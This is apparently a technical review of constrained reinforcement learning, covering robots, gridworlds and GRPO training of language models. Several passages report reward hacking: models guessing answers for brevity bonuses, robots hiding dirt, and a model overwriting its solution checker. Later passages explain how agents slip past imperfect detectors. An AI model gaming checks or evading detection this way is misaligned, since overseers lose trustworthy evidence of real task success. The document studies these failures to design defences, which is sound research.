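The agent maximises the expected total of Σ λₘgₘ, where gₘ is positive when the robot satisfies constraint m with room to spare and negative when the robot breaks it. This is a weighted sum of rewards in which the weights λₘ change during training rather than staying fixed. The weight on falling settled early because the robot soon learned not to fall, while the weights on the final pose kept rising.

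For comparison, the researchers wrote five conventional rewards. Each combined a penalty of 1 for falling with a term for being close to the upright pose. Some rewarded the pose at every step, and others only at the end or when it improved. To make the comparison fairer, they trained the constrained agent with only the constraints on pose and falling. In simulation, it reached the upright pose, but none of the agents trained with the five rewards did.

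The researchers then ran an agent trained with all five kinds of constraint on the real robot, without further training. The robot stood up from all 19 poses they tried, including nine difficult ones with the knees extended. This is stronger evidence than simulation alone that the method is practical, but they did not run any of the reward-trained agents on the real robot.

The simulated comparison also changed more than the method of choosing weights. The conventional rewards combined the positions and speeds of all the joints into a single distance. The constrained agent had 12 separate pose limits, each with its own multiplier, so it could put more weight on whichever joint was furthest behind. A fairer test of adaptive weights would compare them with fixed weights on the same 12 signals. Ishihara and colleagues say they do not claim that every reward function would fail at the task.

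They also added the constraints one by one. These results are averages over ten simulated runs, and a pose score of 1 is perfect.

| Constraints | Pose score | Body contact with floor | Peak joint speed (rad/s) | Final sideways tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and falling | 0.925 | 0.5% | 3.0 | 3.9° |
| Body contact added | 0.920 | 0.1% | 8.9 | 6.9° |
| Joint speed added | 0.901 | 1.0% | 1.1 | 3.8° |
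| Tilt added | 0.896 | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.06° |

Each new constraint improved the quantity it limited, sometimes at the expense of another. Adding a limit on body contact to those on pose and falling made the robot touch the floor less but swing its legs almost three times as fast, which could have damaged the hardware. The final agent still did not satisfy every constraint, because the limit on body contact was zero.

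The learning algorithm mattered too. The researchers' own version of SAC, which predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average, learned fastest. Ordinary SAC with multipliers reached a similar level more slowly, and PPO with multipliers failed. In a simpler pendulum task, PPO failed when the constraint applied only to the final step. A designer who tried constraints only with PPO might have wrongly blamed the constraints.

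Without a task reward, training doesn't favour one feasible policy over another. This is fine for a robot that only has to stand up safely, but for tasks such as walking as fast as possible, Ishihara and colleagues recommend combining constraints with a reward.

### Constraining the task return instead

A designer can also keep the auxiliary reward and put the constraint on the task. This suits cases where the auxiliary reward is meant to help the agent learn and the designer's worry is that the agent will pursue it at the task's expense. Let J(π) be the task return of policy π, as before, and H(π) its auxiliary return. The problem is to

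maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference policy. With a multiplier α ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

J(π) + H(π) + α(J(π) − J(π_ref)) = (1 + α)J(π) + H(π) − αJ(π_ref)

The last term does not depend on π, so for a given α the agent trains on (1 + α) times the task reward plus the auxiliary reward. α rises, giving the task reward more weight, when the agent does worse than the reference policy on the task, and falls, though never below zero, when it does better. Dividing the total by 1 + α gives an equivalent objective in which the auxiliary reward has a weight of 1/(1 + α). This weight is 1 when α is 0 and 0.1 when α is 9. The method can therefore reduce the auxiliary reward's weight below its original value of 1 but cannot raise it above 1.

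Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to exploration bonuses in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. These bonuses help in games where points are hard to find, such as Montezuma's Revenge, but distract the agent from scoring in easier games like James Bond. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), uses the best policy for the task reward alone as the reference. If training solved this problem exactly, the final policy would be optimal for the task, and the bonus would only affect which of the equally good optimal policies was chosen.

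The best task policy is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as a stand-in. EIPO alternates between the two policies to collect experience and trains both on it. It switches when the objective stops improving, because switching at every update gave worse results. EIPO's estimates rely on the two policies staying similar.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games. It matched the bonus-trained agent on Montezuma's Revenge and the agent without a bonus on James Bond, and they report consistent gains across the full set. The bonus-trained agent used one fixed weight for all the games, so the results show the advantage of not having to tune the weight for each game, but a separately tuned weight might have done better on some of them.

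Lee and colleagues changed the reference policy in their method, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO). HEPO is meant for robotics, where designers often write a detailed auxiliary reward, called a heuristic, because the task reward is too sparse to learn from. A policy trained on the task reward alone may then be very poor, so requiring the agent to match it achieves little. HEPO instead requires the agent to do at least as well on the task as a policy trained only on the heuristic.

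The choice of reference strongly affects what these methods can guarantee. The table shows the exact solutions for a parcel robot that earns a bonus of 1.5 per inspection, in the original task and in the variant where one parcel in five is damaged. A robot trained only on the bonus would inspect forever and have a task return of 0.

| Task | Reference policy | Required task return | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
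| Original | Best for the task (EIPO) | 10 | Deliver at once |
| Original | Best for the bonus (HEPO) | 0 | Inspect forever |
| Damaged parcels | Best for the task (EIPO) | 9 | Inspect once, then deliver |
| Damaged parcels | Best for the bonus (HEPO) | 0 | Inspect forever |

EIPO's constraint protects task performance when inspection helps the agent do the task, but it cannot make the agent inspect when doing so lowers the task return. HEPO's constraint rules out nothing here because the reference policy is so bad at the task. HEPO is useful only if the heuristic already produces a competent agent, and even then the constraint only requires the new agent to match that agent's performance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the optimal policy.

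In their experiments, however, the method with the less demanding guarantee performed better. They trained each method five times on each of 29 simulated tasks, in which robots walk, fly or handle objects. The benchmarks supplied carefully engineered heuristics. A HEPO agent had a 62% probability of beating, by any margin, one trained only on the heuristic, and the confidence interval stayed above 50%. EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone, but neither EIPO nor a fixed sum of the two rewards surpassed training on the heuristic alone, in the case of the sum perhaps because no single weight suited all 29 tasks. When the researchers changed only HEPO's reference policy in a test on three of the tasks, a reference trained on the task reward also gave worse results.

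A second experiment tested poorly written heuristics. Twelve graduate students each had a short time to write a reward for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. Half of them used HEPO while refining their reward and half used PPO, so that the rewards would not all favour one algorithm. Lee and colleagues then trained agents with both algorithms on all twelve rewards. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and a policy trained on the benchmark's own heuristic scored 1. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs, was 0.94 for HEPO and 0.44 for PPO.

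Some of the students' rewards contained serious mistakes. Two had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the robot earned reward for moving away from the cabinet. In another, the action penalty had a weight of 1, whereas the benchmark used 7.5.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.44 overstates the constraint's effect, because PPO received only the students' rewards while HEPO also received the task reward. The published comparison on the students' rewards doesn't include a fixed sum of the two rewards, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the constraint and how much from adding the task reward, which indicates whether the agent opened the cabinet. The experiment also covers only one task.

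Potential-based shaping scored 0.00 on the same twelve rewards and did no better than the task reward alone on the 29 benchmark tasks. This was a weak test of shaping, although Lee and colleagues present it as evidence against relying on an unchanged optimal policy. They used the heuristic reward itself as the potential. A good potential estimates the return still available from a state, whereas a heuristic reward scores a single step. It may also include terms that make the potential depend on actions, such as a penalty on large actions, so the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy may not have applied.

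HEPO collects half of its experience with each policy, so it needs no more data than PPO. But it has to store and train two policies, and Lee and colleagues expect the memory this requires to hinder its use with large language models.

### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

The examples so far mostly assume that the task reward measures the job correctly. In the cleaning gridworld mentioned earlier, Osei instead used a constraint to correct a bad proxy reward. The robot has to carry four units of dirt to a bin, one at a time, but it can also cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward counts cells that don't look dirty, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

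Osei trained one agent on the proxy and another with a cost of 1 for covering dirt and for ending an episode holding undelivered dirt. The proxy starts at 20 and can reach 24. These results are from one final episode for each agent.

| | Proxy only | With the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| True reward (out of 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The proxy reward cannot tell the two agents apart, although only one of them delivered anything. Osei explains the difference with an accounting identity:

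proxy gain = true reward + cost

It follows from what can happen to each unit of dirt. The last column is the proxy gain minus twice the cost, because Osei fixed the weight on the cost at 2.

| Outcome for one unit of dirt | Proxy gain | True reward | Cost | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Picked up but never delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
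| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the cost is at most K in every episode, the true reward is at least the proxy gain minus K. This bound always holds, but a robot that does nothing also satisfies it, because its proxy gain, cost and true reward are all zero.

With a weight of 1, the proxy gain minus the cost equals the true reward, because Osei knew both ways of cheating and wrote the cost to match them. A designer who can write such a cost could therefore reward deliveries directly. The harder case is a cheat that the designer has not anticipated. The method is a violation penalty with a fixed weight, and Osei leaves versions with an adjusted multiplier or a hard limit to future work.

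The reported totals do not quite support the claim that the second agent stopped abandoning dirt. Its proxy gain was 3 but it made only two deliveries, so it must have picked up a third unit and kept it, and Osei counts a cost of 1 for this agent. Osei lists a proxy gain of 2 for the proxy-only agent, although going from 20 to 23 is a gain of 3. A unit still in the robot's hands would explain the difference.

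Discounting may explain the abandoned dirt. The robot earns 1 as soon as it picks up dirt and loses 2 only at the end of the episode. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 or more steps away counts for less than 1. Picking up dirt early and never delivering it can therefore give a higher return than leaving it on the floor. The agent's input also doesn't include the time, so its policy can't depend on how soon the penalty is due.

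The comparison has other confounds. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes and the proxy-only agent for 500. Half of every training batch for the penalised agent came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, and the paper does not mention giving these to the proxy-only agent. In an earlier version, a bug overwrote the demonstrations during training and the penalised agent's true reward fell back towards that of the proxy-only agent, so the penalty alone was apparently not enough. Training a proxy-only agent for 800 episodes with the same demonstrations would show how much the penalty contributed, and testing more than one grid layout would show whether the result depends on where the dirt was.

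## What happens when language models are trained this way?

Developers of language models face the same choice as designers of robots. They want answers that are correct, but also short, readable and in the right format. A common practice, according to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026), is to give each of these qualities a reward, set the weights by hand and keep them fixed throughout training.

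### From a response to an update

When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, each action adds a token. Yang and colleagues define the state as the prompt plus the text so far. The current state and the added token fully determine the next state, so the only randomness is in which token the model chooses. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If the model works as an agent, the episode is its whole run, and the text also includes the results of its actions, such as a program's output.

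Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no second network to predict returns. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. The program scores them and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

It then raises the probability of tokens in responses with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens in responses with negative advantages, limiting the size of each change as PPO does. If one response in a group of four is correct, it has an advantage of 1.73 and the other three each have an advantage of −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

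### Rewards for length, format and steps

Auxiliary rewards for language models cover format, length, style and, for programs, running time. Length is a frequent target because reasoning models often write thousands of unnecessary tokens. The developers of the model Kimi k1.5, for example, subtracted a length penalty from the reward. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that applying this method to a model with 1.5 billion parameters shortened its responses to mathematics problems from 10,280 tokens to 4,050 on average, but reduced its accuracy from 48.6% to 35.0%.

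Developers can also reward each step of a solution, using a process reward model to score it. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the language model can increase it by writing needless steps. Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, for a total of 2.6. Restating the question as a fourth step with a score of 0.95 raises the total to 3.55. One remedy is to use the lowest score instead of the sum. The solution then gets 0.8 with or without the extra step, and no added step can raise its reward.

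### When a bonus replaces the task

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a program adds a simple bonus to a reward for correct answers. In one mathematics experiment, the bonus went to every response shorter than 200 tokens. In another, it went to every response with a negative final answer, to imitate a flaw in a grading program. A correct response could earn the first bonus if it was short, but it could earn the second only on the roughly 5% of problems whose answer was negative.

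The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. "Solved" is the share of new problems that the model got right at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | Brevity bonus: solved | Brevity bonus: average tokens | Negative-answer bonus: solved | Negative-answer bonus: negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 497 | 8% | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 63% | 310 | 63% | 4% |
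| Correctness and bonus, equal weights | 22% | 9 | 4% | 100% |
| Correctness 0.9, bonus 0.1 | 21% | 9 | 62% | 4% |
| Lower of the two rewards | 22% | 9 | 5% | 76% |

With the brevity bonus, the models stopped working through problems and guessed the answers instead. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a smaller model trained with equal weights answered 1 without any working, but the correct answer is 4. Models that earned a bonus for fast programs wrote programs that ended immediately without solving the problem.

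Taking the lower of the two rewards did not help here, although the same operation removes the incentive to pad a solution with steps. A correct but long answer now gets no reward, so guessing may be the easiest way for a model that cannot yet solve problems briefly to get any reward.

Li and colleagues explain the failure with a model that has two main options. Suppose a quick guess is always short and is right 10% of the time, while working the problem out is right 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. With equal weights on correctness and shortness, guessing earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 on average and working earns 0.91 + 0.1 = 1.01. They prove that in a simplified version of GRPO, which applies the average update at every step, the model ends up always guessing, even if it mostly worked problems out at first.

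They attribute the failure to how the rewards are combined, because each reward is meaningful on its own. But this example is also an ordinary case of giving an auxiliary reward too much weight. The earlier condition for a harmless bonus limits the weight on brevity to (0.91 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.9, and equal weights exceed that limit. The failure at a weight of 0.1 needs more explanation.

### Why a small weight may not stay small

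This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose a problem is so hard that none of the four responses is correct, and only one of them is short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. The short response then gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a single correct response would get in a group with no bonuses. A weight of 0.001 would give the same advantage.

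Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe weight on the bonus when correctness has a weight of 1, in a case where no response can earn both rewards. The second column of the table is for training without the division, and the other two are for GRPO from different starting points.

| Chance that working the problem out succeeds | No division | GRPO, model mostly works problems out | GRPO, model mostly pursues the bonus |
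|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.21 | None found |

Compared with training without the division, GRPO tolerates a larger bonus on easy problems but only a smaller one on hard problems. In the last case, the bonus outweighed the main reward at every weight tested, down to 0.001. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so no single weight is safe for all of them in this simplified model.

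In a sweep of weights for the negative-answer bonus on Qwen3-1.7B, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to almost 100% negative answers. Smaller weights in this range only delayed the outcome. A weight of 0.1 was harmless on the larger Qwen3-4B, so a weight that works on one model may fail on another. The sweep did not include weights below 0.1, and GRPO without the division was tested only with equal weights. A small weight without the division is an obvious alternative that was not tested.

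The experiments also started from unusually difficult conditions. Responses could have at most 512 tokens, and the untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 497, so many of its responses were probably cut off before they reached an answer. Only 5% of its attempts were correct. The division favours the bonus most when success is rare, as it was at the start of training.

A model with 30 billion parameters and a limit of 4,096 tokens was right 54% of the time before training. Giving the brevity bonus the same weight as correctness made its accuracy unstable, and it finished at 58%, compared with 71% after training on correctness alone. The brevity bonus thus did less damage to a model that could already solve many problems. But the negative-answer bonus reduced its accuracy to 4%, so a large model that starts out fairly accurate can still lose nearly all of that accuracy when a bonus conflicts with the task.

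### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

The defence that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), gives no bonus for a wrong answer. If P is 1 for a correct answer and A is 1 for a short one, the reward is

P(1 + λA)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer receives a reward of 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. If every response in a group is wrong, they all receive 0, so a short guess is rewarded no more than a long one.

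To choose which reward the others should depend on, the program first trains a copy of the model briefly on each reward alone, then selects the one that changes the model's behaviour least. The idea is that a reward which is easy to exploit pulls the model towards responses it would almost never have written before. This test selected correctness in every experiment, but a designer who already knows that correctness matters most can skip it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in behaviour does not guarantee that a reward matches the designer's aims.

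TAG prevented the collapse in all the main experiments. With the brevity bonus, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63% after training on correctness alone, and its responses were 44% shorter. With the negative-answer bonus, TAG matched training on correctness alone. On programming problems, it matched the success rate of correctness-only training and made programs somewhat faster.

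TAG still rewards trading accuracy for brevity, though. Suppose long solutions are right 60% of the time and short ones 40%. With λ = 1, long solutions get an average reward of 0.3 and short ones 0.4, so the model gets more reward by writing short solutions, even though it makes more mistakes. The proof that TAG always favours the main task excludes this case because it assumes that aiming for brevity never makes a short, correct answer more likely. In the experiments, training for brevity did reduce accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different family, was right 77% of the time after training on correctness alone, but 63% after training with TAG and a brevity bonus.

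A developer who can accept only a small loss of accuracy therefore still has to find a suitable λ. A constraint would let the developer state the acceptable accuracy directly.

### Stopping a reward at a chosen level

Researchers used constraints in language-model training before GRPO became common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a *reward model* (a network trained to predict human ratings) scores each response. This score is a proxy reward, and beyond some point the language model can raise it by writing responses that people find worse. For example, the model may become wordy or invent information to sound more expert.

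Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied rewards made up of several such scores. They call the score at which quality starts to fall a *proxy point*. To find these points, they used GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely its reply matched a reference reply in wording, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The procedure had three steps:

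1. Train separate models on each score alone, and regularly measure quality with a different set of metrics.
2. Plot quality against the score, and find where it stops rising and begins to fall.
3. Fit a surface to the results for both scores together, and take its highest point.

The third step matters because the scores are correlated, so raising one can affect the other. The best combination differed from the two points the researchers found by considering each score separately.

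They then used these points as thresholds in several constrained problems, with multipliers that changed during training.

| Objective | Constraint on each score |
|---|---|
| Maximise the weighted scores | At most its proxy point |
| Stay as close as possible to the original model | At least its proxy point |
| Stay as close as possible to the original model | Exactly its proxy point |
| None | Exactly its proxy point |

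An "at least" constraint stops rewarding a score once it reaches the threshold, but the score can still rise as a side effect of raising the other score. An "exactly" constraint prevents this because its multiplier can become negative, which turns the reward into a penalty when the score is too high.

Moskovitz and colleagues report that constrained training kept the scores in their useful range and improved the measured quality. They tested only one small model on one set of conversations, and measured quality with an average of automatic metrics instead of human judgement. The method replaces a search for weights with a search for thresholds, which takes several training runs in the basic version. A second version searches for the thresholds during a single run, but still needs regular measurements of true quality.

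Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues also published in 2023, limits harm that developers want to avoid, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues limited rewards that developers wanted to raise, but only up to a point. According to Girgis and colleagues, Safe RLHF trains the model to maximise a reward while keeping safety-related costs within a limit, which makes the trade-off between helpfulness and safety explicit.

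### Can multipliers rescue GRPO?

Li and colleagues tested a constrained method, and it collapsed too. Qwen3-4B trained with this method solved 22% of problems in the brevity experiment and 4% in the negative-answer experiment, about the same as with equal weights.

This was a poor test of constraints in general. The researchers required the bonus behaviour in at least half of all responses and reported only one setting of the multiplier's starting value and step size. In the negative-answer experiment, only about 5% of problems have a negative answer, so a model that meets this requirement must get at least 45% of all problems wrong, which no sensible designer would require. The model still went far beyond the requirement, giving negative answers to 92% of problems.

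The brevity requirement was more reasonable, and the failure there is more informative. Once more than half of the responses were short, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 updates. The model then continued to train on correctness alone, but it never recovered. One likely reason is that it had almost stopped writing long solutions, so few good ones were left to reinforce. Dividing by the standard deviation may also have contributed. The program combined the two rewards first, so even a tiny multiplier gave short guesses their full advantage in groups without a correct answer.

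To address this last problem, Girgis and colleagues propose Constrained GRPO, which standardises each signal separately within the group before combining them using the multipliers. This keeps the effect of a small weight small. In the group with one short response and no correct ones, correctness contributes nothing, and brevity with a weight of 0.1 gives the short response an advantage of 0.17 instead of 1.73. Li and colleagues also tested separate standardisation, but only with equal fixed weights, and it collapsed like the other methods.

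Standardising the signals separately also changes their effective weights. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, four are correct and one breaks a formatting rule, and that correctness and formatting each have a weight of 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 0.33 for formatting. If the program combines the signals first, one violation cancels exactly one correct answer, in line with their equal weights. If it standardises them separately, one violation counts as much as 1.5 correct answers, because violations are rarer in this group. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian.

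One objection to combining the signals before normalising them is that they all share one divisor. Raising the multiplier on one requirement increases the divisor, which shrinks the contribution of every other signal. Within a single group, this makes the update smaller but keeps the balance between the other signals the same. Across many prompts, the balance changes because the model learns less about every goal from prompts where that requirement varies most.

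In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava at most 1% of the time and running low on battery at most 1% of the time. When the program combined the signals before standardising them, both violation rates fell almost to zero and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. This made the agent more cautious than the designer had asked for. When the program standardised each signal separately, the rates rose towards the permitted 1%, and the results varied less between five training runs.

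### Fixed weights against multipliers in driving

The same researchers trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan a car's path. The benchmark's score combines progress, comfort and similar measures, but drops to zero for any scene in which the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. The constrained models had to avoid each of the first three faults 99% of the time. (The model almost always obeyed traffic lights in early tests, so the researchers set no constraint for them.)

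All the GRPO models in this table except the one trained on the benchmark score used separate standardisation.

| Training | Score on real scenes | Score on synthetic scenes | Progress on real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.836 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 0.370 | 0.954 |
| GRPO, fixed weights chosen from earlier behaviour | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.890 |
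| GRPO on the benchmark score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.944 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.721 |
| Constrained GRPO | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.796 |

With fixed weights, the model made more progress along the route but drove less safely, and its overall score was worse than before training. Both constrained methods made less progress but scored higher overall. PPO with multipliers did better than Constrained GRPO on the synthetic scenes. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from using constraints rather than from the new way of standardising.

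However, the researchers tried only two sets of fixed weights. The second put 80% of the weight on staying in the drivable area, because the model was weakest there, and this change alone raised the score from 0.490 to 0.623. More attempts might have narrowed the gap further. A stronger comparison would have used the average multipliers from a constrained run as fixed weights, as the ReLOAD experiments did. The constrained model also missed its targets on the real test scenes. It stayed in the drivable area 93% of the time and avoided causing collisions 96%.

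Training directly on the driving benchmark's score worked badly, even though the score resembles TAG in letting any serious fault cancel the rest of the reward. Girgis and colleagues suggest that the model learns too little when one fault reduces the whole reward to zero. TAG's bonus depends only on correctness, which the models could already achieve at least occasionally, whereas the driving score gives no credit unless the model succeeds on four safety measures at once. This may explain the different results, but neither study tested it.

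Some requirements don't need a multiplier. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for medical agents, applies Constrained GRPO, but before the agent chooses an action, it also removes any that the environment does not allow. Training can then focus on the differences between valid ways of handling a patient's case.

### Making accuracy the constraint

A developer who wants shorter answers can swap the roles of the two rewards, so that the model maximises brevity while keeping accuracy above a threshold. EIPO and HEPO protected the task reward similarly in control problems. Girgis and colleagues tried this swap on school mathematics problems, adding constraints on response format and on giving a whole-number answer. They compared Constrained GRPO with GDPO, an existing method that standardises each reward separately but has no multipliers.

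| Model size (parameters) | GDPO: correct | GDPO: tokens | Constrained GRPO: correct | Constrained GRPO: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9% | 297 | 71.2% | 293 |
| 3 billion | 77.0% | 330 | 80.2% | 350 |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 127 | 88.7% | 257 |

The comparison is clearest for the smallest model, where the two methods produced responses of almost the same length and the constrained model was right more often. The largest improvement in accuracy, on the 7-billion-parameter model, is harder to interpret because the constrained responses were twice as long. GDPO may have placed too much weight on brevity for that model. The published table contains only one GDPO result per model size, so it does not show what other weights would have achieved.

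Standardising the signals before combining them also mattered on the largest model. When the program combined them first, the constrained model got only 73.1% of problems right, less than GDPO. Adding multipliers to standard GRPO is therefore not enough to protect accuracy. PPO with multipliers reached 89.1% on the same model with somewhat longer responses, but was less accurate than Constrained GRPO on the two smaller models.

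### Shortening answers without a length reward

Gao and colleagues start from the same constrained problem but don't reward brevity at all. Their method, performance-aware length updating (PALU), gives each question its own limit on the number of tokens. The model earns reward only for correct answers, and the program cuts off any response that reaches the limit. The limit then changes as follows:

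1. It starts at 16,000 tokens for every question.
2. On each later pass through the data, the program checks how often the model answered that question correctly last time.
3. If the success rate was at least 80%, the limit falls. In the main experiment, the reduction was the difference between the longest correct response and the median one.
4. If the success rate was lower, the limit returns to 16,000.

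The model writes eight responses to each question, so at least seven must be correct before the limit falls. Gao and colleagues argue that adjusting a multiplier gradually needs careful tuning and takes too long for language models, so PALU switches between shortening answers and protecting accuracy. The parcel robot jumped in a similar way between delivering at once and inspecting forever, but each of PALU's switches affects the limit for only one question.

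PALU never rewards a short wrong answer, so it avoids the incentive that led other models to guess. The table compares its results, averaged over five sets of mathematics and science problems, with those of some other methods Gao and colleagues list for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. ShorterBetter penalises responses for differing from a target length, ALP adjusts its length penalty to the difficulty of the question, and AutoThink trains the model in several stages.

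| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6% | 10,280 |
| Kimi k1.5's length penalty | 35.0% | 4,050 |
| ShorterBetter | 41.1% | 2,211 |
| ALP | 53.4% | 3,979 |
| AutoThink, final stage | 55.7% | 4,893 |
| PALU | 56.2% | 3,537 |

PALU had the best accuracy of the methods in the full comparison and used about a third of the original tokens. However, length penalties do not always reduce accuracy, since the model trained with ALP also became more accurate. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on correctness alone, so it is unclear how much of PALU's accuracy gain came from the moving limit rather than from ordinary training on correct answers.

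Gao and colleagues also trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and science questions, and report that PALU made responses shorter and more accurate at every size. Both comparison methods had a fixed target of 8,000 tokens. On science questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses already averaged about 6,500 tokens before training, so this target did little to shorten them. The experiment shows that one length target does not suit every subject, but choosing a separate target for each subject might have narrowed PALU's advantage.

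PALU depends on correct responses to the same question varying in length. In the models Gao and colleagues examined, the longest were two to three times as long as the shortest. If every correct response had the same length, lowering the limit by even one token could cut them all off, reducing accuracy on that question from 100% to zero.

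## What if the constraint measures the wrong thing?

Training can only enforce a constraint on something the program can measure. The parcel robot could earn its inspection bonus by scanning the wall, and it could avoid a cost based on the same scanner signal in the same way. Such a cost is a proxy, so an agent can satisfy the measured constraint while breaking the intended one. Osei's cleaning robot avoided this problem because its cost exactly equalled the gap between the proxy and true rewards, but designers rarely know that gap. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constrained reinforcement learning only shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights.

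### What does a constraint still change?

Suppose again that turning the parcel to face the scanner takes an extra step, so a real inspection takes two steps and scanning the wall takes one. The table compares a bonus of 1.5 per scan with a constraint that the robot must scan at least once before each delivery.

| Policy | Task return | Return with the bonus | Meets the constraint? | Inspects the parcel? |
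|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 10 | 10 | No | No |
| Scan the wall once, then deliver | 9 | 10.5 | Yes | No |
| Turn the parcel, scan it, then deliver | 8.1 | 9.45 | Yes | Yes |
| Scan the wall forever | 0 | 15 | Yes | No |

The robot does best to scan the wall forever under the bonus, but under the constraint it does best to scan the wall once and deliver, because further scans earn nothing. The constraint limits the damage, but the robot still doesn't inspect anything. It has an incentive to meet the threshold with as little effort as possible, and more thorough training makes it more likely to find the fake inspection. The constraint also doesn't prevent exploits the designer didn't list, such as those that use flaws in the task reward itself.

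If the measured cost is never lower than the real cost, every policy that meets the measured constraint also meets the intended one, although the measured constraint may exclude some acceptable policies. If the measured total cost is too low by at most ε for every policy, the designer can compensate by lowering the limit by ε. But designers usually estimate measurement error from ordinary behaviour, and training may lead the agent to behaviour where the error is much larger.

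### A detector that misses some violations

Suppose inspections take one step again, and a camera flags a random fraction q of uninspected deliveries. The robot loses P for each flag, so delivering without inspecting incurs a penalty of qP and returns 10 − qP on average. Inspecting first returns 9, so P has to be above 1/q for inspection to be the better choice.

| Share of violations caught (q) | Effective penalty when P = 1.5 | Return from delivering at once | P must be above |
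|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.35 | 8.65 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 9.1 | 1.67 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 9.55 | 3.33 |

At 60%, a penalty that worked with a perfect camera no longer makes the robot inspect.

A Lagrange multiplier can correct for random misses if the threshold is zero. As long as the robot skips some inspections, the camera catches some of the skips and the multiplier keeps rising. The multiplier therefore eventually passes 1/q, even if the designer doesn't know q. If the threshold is above zero, the misses loosen the requirement. For example, if the designer allows flags on 3% of parcels and the camera catches 60% of violations, the robot can leave 5% of parcels uninspected.

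False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the camera also flags some properly inspected parcels, the robot can avoid every flag only by never delivering. With a threshold of zero, the multiplier will keep rising until the robot stops delivering.

A larger penalty doesn't help if the camera's misses follow a pattern. Suppose the camera doesn't cover one of two equally close exits. The robot can deliver uninspected parcels through that exit for a return of 10, whatever P is. The camera may have caught 95% of violations before training because the robot seldom used that exit, but the penalty's effect depends on the share it catches after the robot has adapted.

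### Should training penalise flagged responses or discard them?

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of defences against reward hacking in code, tested imperfect detectors on a language model. The model, Qwen3-4B, was trained with GRPO on programming problems, but a flaw in the setup let it replace the function that checked its solutions with its own. Before training, it did this or tried to in 0.09% of responses. Without a defence, the model learned to exploit the flaw in every run, usually after 80 to 100 updates, and the trained models did so in 79% of responses to test problems.

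The researchers compared two ways of using a detector. The first subtracts a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution from the reward of each flagged response. The second discards flagged responses so that they don't affect the update. The researchers trained three models in each setting and simulated weaker detectors by flipping some of a perfect detector's labels.

With a perfect detector, the hacking rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with discarding. Both groups of models solved more problems than models trained without the flaw. With detectors that were 90% and 70% accurate, penalties prevented more hacking than discarding did but harmed the models' programming more. Across all the detectors in the study, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with discarding and one with penalties.

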